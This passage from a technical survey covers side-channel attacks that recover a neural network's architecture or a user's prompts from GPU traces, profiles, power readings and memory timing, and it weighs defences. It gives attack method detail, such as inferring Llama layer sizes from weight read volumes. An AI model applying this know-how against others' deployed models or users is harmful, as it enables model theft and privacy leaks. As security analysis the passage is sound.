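Fusion saves time mainly by avoiding memory traffic. *Applying Graph Explanation to Operator Fusion* (2025) describes the aim as reducing transfers between the chip and its external memory, because each transfer takes time and power. Without fusion, a convolution, a batch normalisation and a ReLU write three feature maps to memory, and the chip reads two of them straight back for the next kernel. A fused kernel applies all three steps to each value before writing it.

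Batch normalisation is especially easy to merge. During inference it uses fixed numbers for each channel: a mean $\mu$, a variance $\sigma^2$, a scale $\gamma$, a shift $\beta$ and a small constant $\epsilon$. If $w \cdot x$ is the convolution's output, then

$$\gamma\,\frac{w \cdot x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta = w' \cdot x + b', \qquad w' = \frac{\gamma\,w}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad b' = \beta - \frac{\gamma\,\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

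The compiler can calculate the new filters $w'$ and the constant $b'$ in advance. At run time, this leaves a convolution and the addition of $b'$, which is the same computation as an ordinary convolution with a constant term. No trace can therefore show whether the original network had a batch normalisation layer there.

The table gives invented figures for a block with 56 × 56 × 64 feature maps, in the style of the earlier example.

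| Kernel | Duration (µs) | Read (MB) | Written (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 110 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Batch normalisation | 9 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| ReLU | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All three fused | 111 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Fusion removes two of the three kernels and about two-thirds of the memory traffic. The separate kernels take 14% longer than the fused one in these figures, in line with the 14% to 15% that Li and colleagues measured when they stopped TVM from fusing a convolution with its neighbours.

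The convolution is still easy to recognise, since the fused kernel looks almost the same as the convolution alone. A labeller trained on unfused traces fails for other reasons. One is that CTC allows at most one label per kernel. VGG19 with batch normalisation has 58 layers, but if its compiled trace had one kernel for each convolution, pooling and fully connected layer, it would have only 24 kernels. Even a perfect labeller would miss at least 34 layers, an LER of 0.59 against the original layer list.

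Context also misleads the labeller, because a batch normalisation or ReLU follows every convolution in DeepSniffer's training graphs, whereas most convolutions in a compiled VGG directly follow another convolution. TVM can also merge a shortcut's addition into the preceding convolution, and the combined kernel then reads the earlier feature map too. In the invented block, this kernel would read 1.50 MB and write 0.80 MB, much like a separate addition, but would run about ten times as long. A labeller that was not trained on such kernels has no correct label for them.

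Fusion removes less of the evidence for layer sizes and connections. DeepSniffer estimates sizes from the data that each ReLU reads. Fusion eliminates the separate ReLU kernels, but the fused kernel still writes the output feature map. It also reads the shortcut's earlier feature map from memory, so the addresses still show where the shortcut began.

Some compilers even merge convolutions. *Fusing Depthwise and Pointwise Convolutions for Efficient Inference on GPUs* (2024) covers networks that split a convolution into a depthwise one, which filters each channel separately, and a pointwise one, which mixes the channels with 1 × 1 filters. Its method fused between 46% and 58% of the convolutional layers in four networks, which then ran 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as TVM's versions on average. The feature map between two fused convolutions never reaches memory, so its size is missing from the traffic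 too.

### Labellers trained on fused traces

A researcher can also compile the synthetic training graphs, as Li and colleagues did. Their labellers made almost no errors on random networks when using cache counters, but the labels left out the merged layers.

*Layer sequence extraction of optimized DNNs using side-channel information leaks*, by Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), addresses more of the problem with two models. One is a recurrent network with multi-head attention, which makes several direct comparisons between positions in the trace in parallel. It learns how TVM merges operations within and between layers, and predicts the distribution of operations in the trace. The other model learns how operations and layers relate over time, and uses this to predict the layer sequence.

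Separating operations from layers makes sense because the two don't correspond one to one in a compiled network. A fused kernel can combine several layers, while a single LSTM layer consists of several matrix multiplications and activation functions that repeat at every time step. Sun and colleagues describe their framework as the first to work on both convolutional and recurrent networks.

They also introduced an encoding strategy because earlier methods did not converge when trained on optimised networks. One possible explanation is that the CTC loss is infinite when a trace has fewer kernels than labels, as many compiled traces would if the labels listed every original layer. Using a single label for "convolution, batch normalisation and ReLU" would avoid this, but other encodings could also work, and the paper may use one of those. The abstract reports that the framework outperforms earlier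 extraction methods but gives no error rates.

Sun and colleagues state that earlier methods fail on fused networks, which seems to contradict the near-zero errors that Li and colleagues report. The two groups were probably solving different problems. Finding the convolutions in a fused trace is easier than listing every layer that went into it, and cache counters help a great deal. Together, the studies indicate that a labeller trained on unfused traces fails on fused ones, but one trained on fused traces does not necessarily fail.

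*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes DeepCache, an attack on compiled programs running on CPUs. The attacker doesn't need access to the shared library functions that earlier attacks could monitor. Instead, the attacker fills the cache with their own data and checks which parts the network has displaced. The compiler's optimisations create regular patterns that DeepCache can exploit.

### Does tuning make the kernels unpredictable?

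After fusing a graph, TVM chooses a schedule for each operation, which sets how the GPU divides the work into small blocks. Its AutoTVM component runs candidate schedules on the actual GPU and guides the search with a learned model of their speed. If the search produced different schedules each time, an attacker's training traces would not match the target's.

Li and colleagues tested this by tuning a convolution with 200, 400 and 800 trials. They got the same schedule each time, with almost the same duration, memory reads and cache use. They attributed this to the search always looking for the fastest option. An attacker who compiled a convolution of the same size for the same GPU would probably get the target's kernel. They tested only one convolution, so the result doesn't rule out more variation elsewhere.

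Mindgard's *Compilation as defense* (2025) nevertheless recommends the compiler as a security control. The article, from an AI security company, rests on a two-page paper in which Trawicki, Hackett and colleagues (2023), in *Compilation as a Defense*, ran DeepSniffer on four networks compiled with TVM for an A100. They varied the number of tuning trials from 0 to 500 and measured "fidelity", the similarity between the predicted and real architectures on a scale from 0 to 1. They give exact figures for two of the networks:

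| Network | No tuning | 500 trials | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.168 | 0.101 | −39.6% |
| YOLOv4 (an object detector) | 0.222 | 0.126 | −43.3% |

The "up to 43%" in both publications is the relative change for YOLOv4. In absolute terms, tuning lowered fidelity by only 0.07 and 0.10, because the attack had mostly failed before tuning began. TVM had already compiled the untuned networks, so the baseline includes any fidelity lost to compilation itself. Trawicki and colleagues didn't report a run without TVM on the same GPU, so the low baseline could come from compilation, from the A100, which differs greatly from DeepSniffer's original K40, or from the measurements. Trawicki and colleagues describe DeepSniffer as using L2 cache reads and writes, while Hu and colleagues used traffic to main memory.

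The paper also doesn't mention retraining the labeller on TVM traces. Mindgard describes a classifier "trained on standard implementations" and suggests recompiling periodically to force attackers to retrain. The experiment is therefore further evidence that a mismatched labeller fails, but little evidence that compilation would stop an attacker who prepared for it. Recompiling may also change little if AutoTVM keeps finding the same schedules.

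Tuning could still add a lot of GPU time to the attacker's preparation. The experiments took 83 GPU-hours, or about 21 per network across all the settings. At that rate, tuning 6,000 synthetic training graphs would take about 125,000 GPU-hours. This estimate is probably too high, because an attacker would need only one setting and could tune each distinct layer size once.

### What a transformer looks like in a trace

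Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of nearly identical blocks. (Papers often call a block a "layer", but "layer" here still means a single operation.) Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. For every token, fully connected layers produce a query, a key and a value. With these in matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, attention computes

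$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. Several "heads" do this in parallel with different queries.

DeepSniffer has labels for the fully connected layers and the additions in a block, but not for attention or the kind of normalisation that transformers use. It failed when Trawicki and colleagues ran it on RoBERTa, a language model, and they attributed the failure to operations absent from its training data. New training graphs could fix this part of the problem.

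Repeated blocks make the layer sequence easier to infer but less informative. *Chopper* (2025), a paper on profiling language-model training, lists Llama 3 8B with 32 blocks. An observer who can label one block and count the repetitions knows most of the sequence. Comparing the 32 copies would reveal random labelling mistakes, which occur in only a few of them, but not a systematic mistake, which would appear in all of them because identical layers run identical kernels.

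The secret then lies mostly in the number of blocks and their sizes. Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, which its feed-forward part expands to 14,336. It has 32 query heads but only eight for keys and values. While it generates text for a single user, each fully connected layer processes one token at a time, so almost everything it reads is weights. At two bytes per weight, the expected read volumes are:

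| Fully connected layer | Weights | Read (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 33.6 |
| Key, and again for value | 4,096 × 1,024 | 8.4 |
| Attention output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 33.6 |
| Each of three in the feed-forward part | 4,096 × 14,336 | 117.4 |

The weights take about 16 GB in total, far more than a GPU's cache holds, so the GPU must refetch them for every token. Someone who knows that the query matrix is square can take the square root of its 16.8 million weights to get 4,096, then find the other sizes by division. This calculation is not a measured attack, but it suggests that memory traffic would reveal a transformer's sizes more directly than a convolution's, because the read volumes of convolutions also depend on the cache.

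### Fused attention

Fusion hides some of these details too. Without it, the GPU writes a score to memory for every pair of tokens in every head. A prompt of 2,048 tokens with 32 heads produces 134 million scores, or 268 MB, and dividing the number of scores by the square of the prompt length gives the number of heads. FlashAttention, a widely used fused kernel, keeps the scores on the chip and writes only the result, which is 16.8 MB here. Sixteen heads of twice the size would write the same amount, so an observer can't infer the number of heads from the write volume.

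*Blockbuster, Part 1* (2025) presents an algorithm that finds this fusion automatically. It also merges a normalisation and an entire feed-forward part into a single "mega-kernel". A labeller trained on separate layers would then have one kernel to label instead of several, and the expanded values would never reach memory. But the kernel would still have to read all three weight matrices, which total 352 MB in Llama's case. An observer who knew the usual design could divide that total by three matrices, two bytes per weight and 4,096 inputs to get the expanded width of 14,336.

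### Prompt processing and token generation

A language model first processes all the prompt tokens together, then generates its answer one token at a time. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) sorts the most time-consuming kernels into matrix multiplications, fused attention and element-by-element operations. Matrix multiplications dominate both phases, but their efficiency and hardware use differ substantially between the two.

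A fully connected layer does 1,000 times as much arithmetic for a 1,000-token prompt as for one generated token, but uses the same weights. Its duration and write volume therefore differ greatly between prompt processing and token generation, and the software may choose a different kernel for each. A labeller needs training traces from both phases. It would also have to handle prompts of any length, whereas an image network normally has a fixed input size.

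Token generation gives an observer more data, because the model runs the whole stack again for every token in the answer. A 100-token answer produces about 100 near-copies of the same trace, which an observer could average to reduce random noise. The differences between copies are also informative, because the attention kernel reads the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens and so reads more data at each step. In Llama 3 8B, the increase is 4,096 bytes per token in each block. An observer who could measure this increase would learn the combined size of a key and a value.

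### Models on several GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs, so the trace of one GPU covers only part of the network. If the software divides the blocks between two GPUs, each trace of Llama 3 8B has 16 blocks instead of 32. If it divides every matrix, each trace has all 32 blocks, but a feed-forward layer appears half as wide, with 7,168 outputs. An observer with a single trace could label every kernel correctly and still infer the wrong architecture. The GPUs also have to exchange results, which adds communication kernels to the trace. These kernels belong to no layer, but their regular positions could help to mark the parts of a block.

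Matching kernels to layers takes some work in this setting, even for the model's owner. *Chopper* aligns a software record, which an outside observer does not have, with a separate record from the hardware counters, and can then report measurements for a chosen GPU, layer or training step.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, the trace also depends on what the user writes. The feed-forward part of a block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 64 experts per block and uses six for each token. If $u$ is the token's representation, the block's output is

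$$h = u + \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} g_i\, e_i(u)$$

where $e_i$ is expert $i$ and $g_i$ is the weight that the router gives it.

*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu et al., 2025) showed that these choices leak. DeepSeek's implementation runs the experts one after another in a loop. When it processes a prompt, it first groups the tokens by expert, so an observer can at best learn how many tokens each expert received. During generation, it processes one token at a time, so an observer can see which experts ran for that token.

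To measure how much the choices reveal, the researchers first recorded them directly in software. Prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia produced significantly different loads on 353 of the model's 1,664 experts, while prompts about two kinds of cancer differed on only 85. The researchers then built side channels to observe the experts from outside. On GPUs, one used performance counters and another used the hardware that translates memory addresses. Across their CPU and GPU experiments, they report a 99.8% success rate in inferring private inputs from health records and 92.8% in reconstructing the model's responses.

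Ding and colleagues tried to recover users' data, not the architecture, and assumed the attacker already had a copy of the model's code. Their findings still matter for layer labelling, because two runs of the same network can produce different traces. A prompt of 100 tokens creates 600 assignments to experts in each block, and their distribution changes with the topic. A labeller could mistake an expert that receives many tokens and one that receives almost none for layers of different sizes. The synthetic training graphs are also less suitable here because they use random weights. This hardly matters for an image network, but an untrained router would distribute tokens differently from a trained one.

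With enough runs, the variation could help an observer count the experts. Six run for each generated token, and their memory addresses would eventually identify all 64. This works only if the experts run separately. If software combines several experts' multiplications in one call, as with the eight that Tao and colleagues timed together, the trace has one kernel for all of them.

### Attacks on transformer architectures

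No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have recovered a transformer's layer sequence from a kernel trace, and *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* still lists threats to transformers as a direction for future research. The closest result is the 2026 radio study by Xiao and colleagues. Their labeller made fewer errors on BERT variants than on ResNets, so layer labelling can evidently work on transformers. But BERT processes its whole input at once, so the study did not test token-by-token generation. It also did not test mixture-of-experts layers.

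*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used much coarser signals, reading a GPU's power use and temperature about seven times a second. Any user of the machine could take these readings without special permissions. In a small translation model, power rose in steps as the output grew longer, and models with more blocks produced more steps. A convolutional network drew nearly constant power. The researchers attribute the transformer's clearer patterns to its repeated blocks.

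They then trained classifiers on recordings of published models and on two-minute recordings of nine transformers they had built themselves. For the nine, the classifiers always identified the number of heads correctly, and the number of blocks with at least 96% accuracy. However, the test recordings came from the same nine models as the training recordings. Those models had 6, 12, 24, 32 or 48 blocks, so the classifiers would have assigned one of those five numbers to a transformer with 20 blocks.

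## Recognising a known architecture from summary profiles

Classifiers like those of Chaudhuri and colleagues can also pick out a whole architecture from a list. An observer profiles many published networks in advance, then finds the one whose profile best matches the target model's. If $C$ is the list of candidate architectures and $x$ is the target's profile, the classifier returns

$$\hat{f} = \arg\max_{f \in C} P(f \mid x)$$

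A correct match gives every layer, connection and size at once, because the design is public. *EZClone* (Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) contrasts this with layer-by-layer methods such as DeepSniffer, which don't recover the exact architecture.

Recognition suits products based on public models. A company that fine-tunes such a model changes its weights and often replaces the last layer, but the other layers usually keep their types, order and sizes. The GPU therefore runs almost the same kernels as it does for the original, which anyone can download and profile. Weiss and colleagues also expect companies to prefer using the best published architectures to designing their own. If they do, a long enough list of known architectures would cover most targets.

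### Networks outside the list

The formula always returns a member of $C$. If the target is a custom ResNet with 40 layers, the best possible answer is a similar model such as ResNet-34. That still reveals the family, which helps an attacker, but the formula doesn't indicate that the match is inexact.

One remedy is to reject a match when the classifier's highest probability is low, but this worked poorly in a test on a different side channel, the scheduling messages of a 5G radio network. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) used these messages to identify whether a device was training a convolutional network, a recurrent network or a transformer, with an average F1 score of 0.930. With the threshold set to reject about 10% of recordings from these three families, the classifier rejected only 11.1% of recordings of anything else, so its confidence barely distinguished familiar recordings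 from unfamiliar ones.

Rejection worked better in *CAPTA* (2026), which describes a way for an online service to identify the language model behind an AI agent. With 20 models on the list and five off it, the method detected 89.9% of the unlisted models and correctly identified 94.7% of the listed ones. But a rejection only shows that the architecture is not on the list, so the observer would need another method to identify it.

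### What a summary profile contains

*InferNet* is the 2026 version of the EZClone work. Both versions use nvprof, an NVIDIA profiler, in a mode that produces an aggregate profile. For each kernel name, the profile lists the number of calls, the total time, the share of all GPU time, and the average, shortest and longest call durations. It gives similar figures for the program's calls to CUDA, such as memory allocations, and records clock speeds, temperature and power. It does not record the order in which the kernels ran.

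An aggregate profile can still show how many layers of a given kind a network has. The call counts below come from the two papers, and the last column comes from the networks' published designs.

| Network | Kernel name (shortened) | Calls in ten inferences | Calls per inference | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | bn_fw_inf | 570 | 57 | 57 batch normalisations |
| GoogLeNet | winograd_128x128 | 190 | 19 | 19 convolutions with 3 × 3 filters |
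| RoBERTa | sgemm_128x64 | 720 | 72 | Three multiplications in each of 24 blocks |
| RoBERTa | sgemm_128x128 | 240 | 24 | One multiplication in each of 24 blocks |

Two networks with the same layers in a different order would have nearly the same profile. This rarely matters when identifying a network from a list of published ones, because they usually differ in the number or sizes of their layers too.

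Recording such a profile requires the highest level of access in the earlier ranking of observers, because the profile includes kernel names. Both papers assume that the observer has the target as an executable file and can run it under nvprof, for instance on their own machine. According to *InferNet*, some cloud platforms still offer older software that lets users profile without administrator rights.

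An observer with that much access may not need a list of known architectures. Weiss and colleagues also replaced the target's copy of PyTorch with one that had PyTorch's own profiler switched on. A program then converted the profiler's record into PyTorch code, reconstructing all the PyTorch vision models they tried. This works only if the target loads PyTorch as a separate library.

### The InferNet experiment

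*InferNet* covers 90 architectures in 21 families, with 60 implemented in PyTorch and 30 in TensorFlow. Most of the TensorFlow networks are also on the PyTorch list, so there are fewer than 70 different designs. The researchers recorded 20 profiles of each network on each of two GPUs, a Tesla T4 and a Quadro RTX 8000. Each profile covers ten inferences, run one at a time on an all-zero input.

Many kernels run in only some of the networks, which leaves gaps in the data. The researchers filled each gap with that measurement's average and added a column for whether the kernel had run. This gave 849 measurements per profile. They trained seven simple classifiers on 75% of the profiles and tested them on the rest. The table gives the share of test profiles that each classifier matched to the right network.

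| Classifier | All 849 measurements | 447 kernel measurements | 27 clock, temperature and power measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 100% | 61.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 99.7% | 99.8% | 43.6% |
| Neural network | 99.1% | 99.9% | 58.7% |
| Logistic regression | 99.1% | 99.4% | 31.5% |
| Nearest centroid | 97.8% | 98.5% | 32.8% |
| K nearest neighbours | 96.0% | 98.8% | 47.3% |
| AdaBoost | 41.8% | 48.6% | 4.0% |

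These detailed results cover only the 60 PyTorch networks, although the paper reports its 100% result for 90 candidates. Random guessing among 60 would be right 1.7% of the time.

The researchers then looked for the smallest useful set of measurements. They used recursive feature elimination, which trains a classifier, discards the least useful measurements and repeats. Three measurements were enough for about 100% accuracy with a random forest, naive Bayes, nearest centroid or k nearest neighbours. These were the total and average time of one matrix-multiplication kernel and the total time of a kernel that adds up partial results. Logistic regression needed 22 measurements to reach its best accuracy, and the neural network needed 17.

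### Why the scores are so high

The training and test profiles come from the same 60 programs, so the test shows whether a classifier can recognise a program it was trained on, run on the same GPU with the same software. Repeated runs of a program launch the same kernels and take almost the same time.

Suppose one kernel takes 10 milliseconds in total in one network and 11 in the most similar network, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. The midpoint is five standard deviations from either value, so a classifier that separates the networks there will almost never confuse them. It needs few profiles to find that midpoint. In the *InferNet* tests, all but two of the classifiers were as accurate with one profile per network as with 20.

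This also explains why three measurements are enough. If each had only four distinguishable levels, they would give 4³ = 64 combinations, enough for 60 networks. Many other sets of three would probably work too. Weiss and colleagues had already reached 100% on 36 networks with three other measurements: the total time of a comparison kernel, the average time of a batch-normalisation kernel and the total time of a convolution kernel.

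Near-perfect scores are common for this kind of task. *InferNet* lists six earlier methods for recognising an architecture from among 5 to 20 candidates, with accuracies from 96.5% to 100%. These methods used signals as different as electromagnetic radiation, cache timing and power, so a high score on a fixed list is weak evidence that one signal reveals more about architecture than another.

Because the method uses little data, adding a network to the list takes only about a minute of profiling. The paper says that profiling every candidate once takes under 30 minutes, which would be right for the 36 networks in EZClone but is too low for 60. Profiling each network 20 times took more than 20 hours, so profiling each once should take about an hour.

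### Modified and pruned models

*InferNet* imitates fine-tuning by reducing the outputs of 56 PyTorch vision networks from 1,000 classes to ten and training the networks on CIFAR-10. It also includes a second set with half of the weights pruned. The classifiers were trained only on profiles of the original networks.

| Classifier | New classes, 3 measurements | New classes, 25 measurements | New classes, 450 measurements | Pruned, 25 measurements |
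|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Naive Bayes | 94.3% | 100% | 63.5% | 100% |
| Nearest centroid | 100% | 100% | 81.4% | 97.5% |
| K nearest neighbours | 100% | 100% | 85.9% | 96.8% |
| Logistic regression | 40.5% | 100% | 58.7% | 94.2% |
| Neural network | 18.9% | 95.2% | 61.4% | 81.3% |
| AdaBoost | 17.6% | 35.4% | 26.3% | 30.4% |

Most classifiers did much worse with all 450 kernel measurements than with the best 25. Weiss and colleagues saw the same effect and attribute it to the last fully connected layer. That layer's size depends on the number of classes, so it changes some of the measurements but not the most useful ones.

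The pruning result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers used unstructured pruning, which sets the smallest-magnitude weights to zero and leaves layer sizes unchanged. According to Weiss and colleagues, PyTorch doesn't skip the zeroed weights, so the GPU does the same multiplications as before. Removing entire filters would shrink the feature maps and change the kernels' durations, and might also change which kernels run.

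*InferNet* concludes that the method works regardless of changes to the architecture. That goes beyond the evidence, because neither test added, removed or resized any layer except the last.

### Changing the GPU or the framework

Accuracy falls sharply when the reference profiles come from a different system. For the GPU test, the researchers trained the classifiers on profiles from one card and tested them on CIFAR-10 versions of the same networks running on the other card. For the framework test, they used 24 vision networks in TensorFlow and PyTorch. All tests used 25 kernel measurements. Each cell gives the share of exact matches, followed by the share with at least the right family.

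| Classifier | RTX 8000 to T4 | T4 to RTX 8000 | PyTorch to TensorFlow | TensorFlow to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 71.4% / 96.7% | 74.6% / 96.3% | 58.2% / 80.0% | 64.1% / 78.3% |
| Random forest | 42.5% / 81.4% | 45.3% / 59.7% | 51.6% / 91.0% | 41.1% / 66.9% |
| K nearest neighbours | 35.2% / 74.1% | 28.1% / 51.2% | 43.5% / 82.7% | 36.7% / 59.9% |
| Nearest centroid | 35.6% / 76.3% | 28.3% / 50.5% | 32.8% / 70.1% | 26.8% / 48.9% |
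| Logistic regression | 34.1% / 78.5% | 28.5% / 48.1% | 26.1% / 67.4% | 20.8% / 41.3% |
| Neural network | 10.7% / 32.5% | 12.0% / 31.1% | 9.3% / 27.6% | 11.2% / 29.4% |
| AdaBoost | 6.2% / 26.1% | 34.1% / 65.2% | 14.1% / 32.6% | 17.9% / 51.7% |

The random forest, which was perfect on a familiar system, identifies fewer than half of the networks correctly on the other GPU. Naive Bayes does best in all four tests, but an attacker without labelled profiles from the target's system could not know in advance which classifier to trust.

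Eight of the 24 networks in the framework test are EfficientNets, so always answering "EfficientNet" would get 33% of the families right. The neural network scores below this baseline in both directions.

The paper also reports how often the right network was among a classifier's five best guesses. Some of these figures are lower than the share of exact matches, which is impossible on the same test data, so the table leaves them out.

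The drop between GPUs probably comes from changed kernel durations, since Weiss and colleagues found that all 25 of their chosen kernels ran on both cards. Their best results, 72.2% and 75.0%, were also close to the later results.

Both cards belong to NVIDIA's Turing generation, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer. *InferNet* calls the profile "hardware-agnostic" within a generation, but that overstates the result, since accuracy falls from 100% to about 73%. Transfer to a newer generation could be harder, because later GPUs may run a different kernel in place of the study's most useful one, volta_sgemm_128x64_tn, which is named after Volta, the generation before Turing.

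Changing the framework causes a different problem, because TensorFlow and PyTorch use largely different kernels. If a kernel from the training data never runs in the target, its measurements are missing and the program fills them in with averages. The network then looks average on the measurements that should distinguish it. The classifiers still did much better than chance, so the two frameworks must have some informative kernels in common.

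The researchers restored the accuracy by training on profiles from both frameworks. The random forest and naive Bayes then reached 100%, k nearest neighbours 96.5%, nearest centroid 95.7%, logistic regression 93.1% and the neural network 84.4%, while AdaBoost stayed at 32.8%. This solves the practical problem for these two frameworks, but it doesn't show transfer from one to the other, because the classifiers now have reference profiles from the framework they are tested on, as in the original experiment.

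Any method that relies on recognising specific kernels, such as the lookup table in the Hermes attack, likewise needs new recordings whenever the target's system runs different kernels. DeepSniffer's features are more general because every kernel has a duration and memory traffic, but an unfamiliar kernel's values can still cause labelling errors.

Recognition makes up for this by being quick to repeat. Profiling 60 networks under twelve combinations of software version and GPU takes 720 profiles, or about 12 hours, whereas DeepSniffer would need 102,000 recorded networks.

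### Recognition from other measurements

DeepPeep, a 2020 method by Kumar Jha and colleagues, used an aggregate profile before EZClone did. Weiss and colleagues report that it could identify a network's family from three hand-picked kernel measurements, but also needed a record of power over time to tell apart members of the same family. It had to observe the target during training. *InferNet* reports that DeepPeep achieved 100% accuracy on 15 candidates. EZClone needed to observe only inference, without a power record, and it told apart closely related networks such as VGG16 and VGG19.

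The timing attacks on shared GPUs showed that recognising an architecture doesn't require kernel names. To help computing centres identify what their machines were running, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, recorded seven readings from each GPU while it trained one of 26 kinds of network. The readings included utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. They reduced a minute of readings to 28 numbers that describe how the seven vary together, discarding the order of the readings in time.

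A random forest identified the network with 93.0% accuracy when these 28 numbers summarised a minute from the middle of a job. A summary that kept more of the time pattern gave 89.8%. With the 28 numbers, accuracy was 81.8% for the first minute of a job, possibly because many jobs start by loading data in much the same way. These figures may be somewhat too high because some test recordings may come from the same jobs as the training recordings. One job can use several GPUs, and the 3,430 jobs supplied more than 17,000 recordings.

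In *Energon*, Chaudhuri and colleagues used their power and temperature readings to recognise published transformers on an NVIDIA A40. They recorded each model 100 times for two minutes and trained a small convolutional network to name its family:

| Models | Families | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight language models | Four | 95% | 89% |
| Eight vision models | Four | 91.25% | 84.75% |

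The averages over five data splits are more reliable. Four of the eight language models belong to the T5 family, so a classifier that always predicted "T5" would score 50%. Once the family was known, further classifiers found the number of attention heads or blocks with 100% accuracy, but they had only two to four models to choose from.

Running other work on the GPU reduced accuracy only slightly. With a matrix multiplication running at the same time, average family accuracy was 89.25% in one test, and in another the same kind of load lowered accuracy by about 4%. Starting at a different temperature from the training recordings could matter more. Chaudhuri and colleagues let the GPU cool to 28 °C before each recording. They consider this unnecessary for a service that runs continuously, but their classifiers were trained on recordings that started with a cool GPU.

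### Recognition compared with sequence labelling

An observer could try recognition first and label the layers only if no listed network fits. The accuracies below are not directly comparable, because recognition is scored per network, while the only cross-GPU result for labelling is scored per reading of the magnetic signal that Maia and colleagues recorded.

| | Recognition | Sequence labelling |
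|---|---|---|
| Data from the target | Totals and averages, without the order of kernels | An ordered trace, or a signal recorded over time |
| Training data | As little as one profile per listed network | Traces of hundreds or thousands of networks, mostly random ones |
| Output | The name of a published network, and with it all layers, connections and sizes | A list of layer types with some errors; connections and sizes take further steps |
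| New architectures | Gives the name of a listed network, or at best rejects the match | Can label them if their layer types were in the training data |
| Transfer to another GPU | 71.4% and 74.6% for the best classifier, within one generation | 61.3% to 93.9%, depending on the card |
| Transfer to another framework | 58.2% and 64.1% for the best classifier | No published measurement for DeepSniffer |

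## Defences and their cost

Recognition and sequence labelling both depend on measurements, so the most direct defence is to keep those measurements from the attacker. A defender can also hide the pattern of memory accesses, or change how the network runs so that even an attacker with accurate measurements would infer the wrong architecture.

Restrictions on access differ in which observers they stop:

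| Restriction | Observers it stops | Observers it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator-only performance counters | Ordinary users who read the counters, as in *Leaky DNN* | Programs that time their own work, the machine's owner, anyone with physical access |
| Coarser clocks | Programs that need to time single kernels | Programs that time longer periods, anyone with physical access |
| A whole GPU for each user | Programs that share the target's GPU | Some programs on neighbouring GPUs, the machine's owner, anyone with physical access |
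| Confidential computing | The machine's owner with a profiler, anyone reading the PCIe bus | Sensors for power, magnetic fields or radio emissions |

### Performance counters and clocks

NVIDIA restricted access to its GPU performance counters after *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) used them to spy on other programs. NVIDIA (2018) rated the problem's severity as low, at 2.2 out of 10, because an attacker needs a user account on the machine. It released new drivers in February 2019. According to NVIDIA's current support page, the restriction applies from driver version 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows. Ordinary users who try to profile a program on these drivers get an error message.

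The restriction also hinders developers who want to profile their own programs. Administrators can restore access for everyone, but this removes the protection. From driver version R610, they can instead give individual users access to either the whole device or only their own GPU context. The narrower permission should be enough for most tuning.

Li and colleagues assume that an attacker can bypass the restriction by installing an older driver. Installing a driver normally requires administrator rights too, so this is mainly a risk where customers administer their own virtual machines.

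Coarser clocks are a defence against programs that measure time instead of reading counters. *NVBleed* suggests them to prevent spying between GPUs. The five kernels of the invented trace last 159 microseconds in total, so a clock that ticked every 100 microseconds would hide the individual kernels. But it would hardly affect the attack by Kim and colleagues, which measures turns of up to 2.1 milliseconds, or 21 ticks. An attacker can also repeat a measurement many times and average the results.

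Legitimate programs also need precise clocks. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes work on GPUs where NVIDIA deliberately restricts one kind of timer. The restricted timer sometimes returned negative durations, and software that times several kernels to choose the fastest could no longer do so reliably. The restriction was also incomplete, because the researchers could still read another clock on the GPU.

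### A separate GPU for each user

Giving each user a whole GPU removes the shared processor cores and caches that the attacks on shared GPUs exploit. Partitioning one GPU between users is a weaker defence. *Behind Bars* found a leak between partitions of an H100, and *Veiled Pathways* describes others that an attacker can exploit without administrator rights.

GPUs in the same server still share some hardware. *NVBleed* measured delays on NVLink, which connects NVIDIA GPUs, and used them to recognise 18 scientific and deep-learning applications. Some information also leaked between virtual machines on Google's cloud.

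Removing NVLink doesn't solve the problem either. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026), Song, Cao and colleagues ran a spy and a target on different GPUs with no link between them. The spy timed reads of its own data in the server's main memory. When the target wrote to many different pages of that memory, the hardware had to look up many addresses, which delayed the spy's reads. At a fixed rate of 4 GB per second, writes spread over a large area delayed the reads by a median of 80 nanoseconds, while writes confined to a small area caused no such delay.

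The spy could use the length of these delays to rank a language model's answers by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). The counters were restricted to administrators, as they are by default. The full attack failed on about a third of newly started targets, and it did not work on a production system that moved data in bursts. Song and colleagues did not try to infer an architecture. A network that fits in GPU memory writes little to main memory, so the spy would have little to measure.

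Placing the two users on separate memory controllers reduced the effect from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one. Separating users this way restricts how a provider can fill a server. A server with two CPUs and six GPUs, like one in the study, might have room for only two customers who distrust each other.

### Confidential GPU computing

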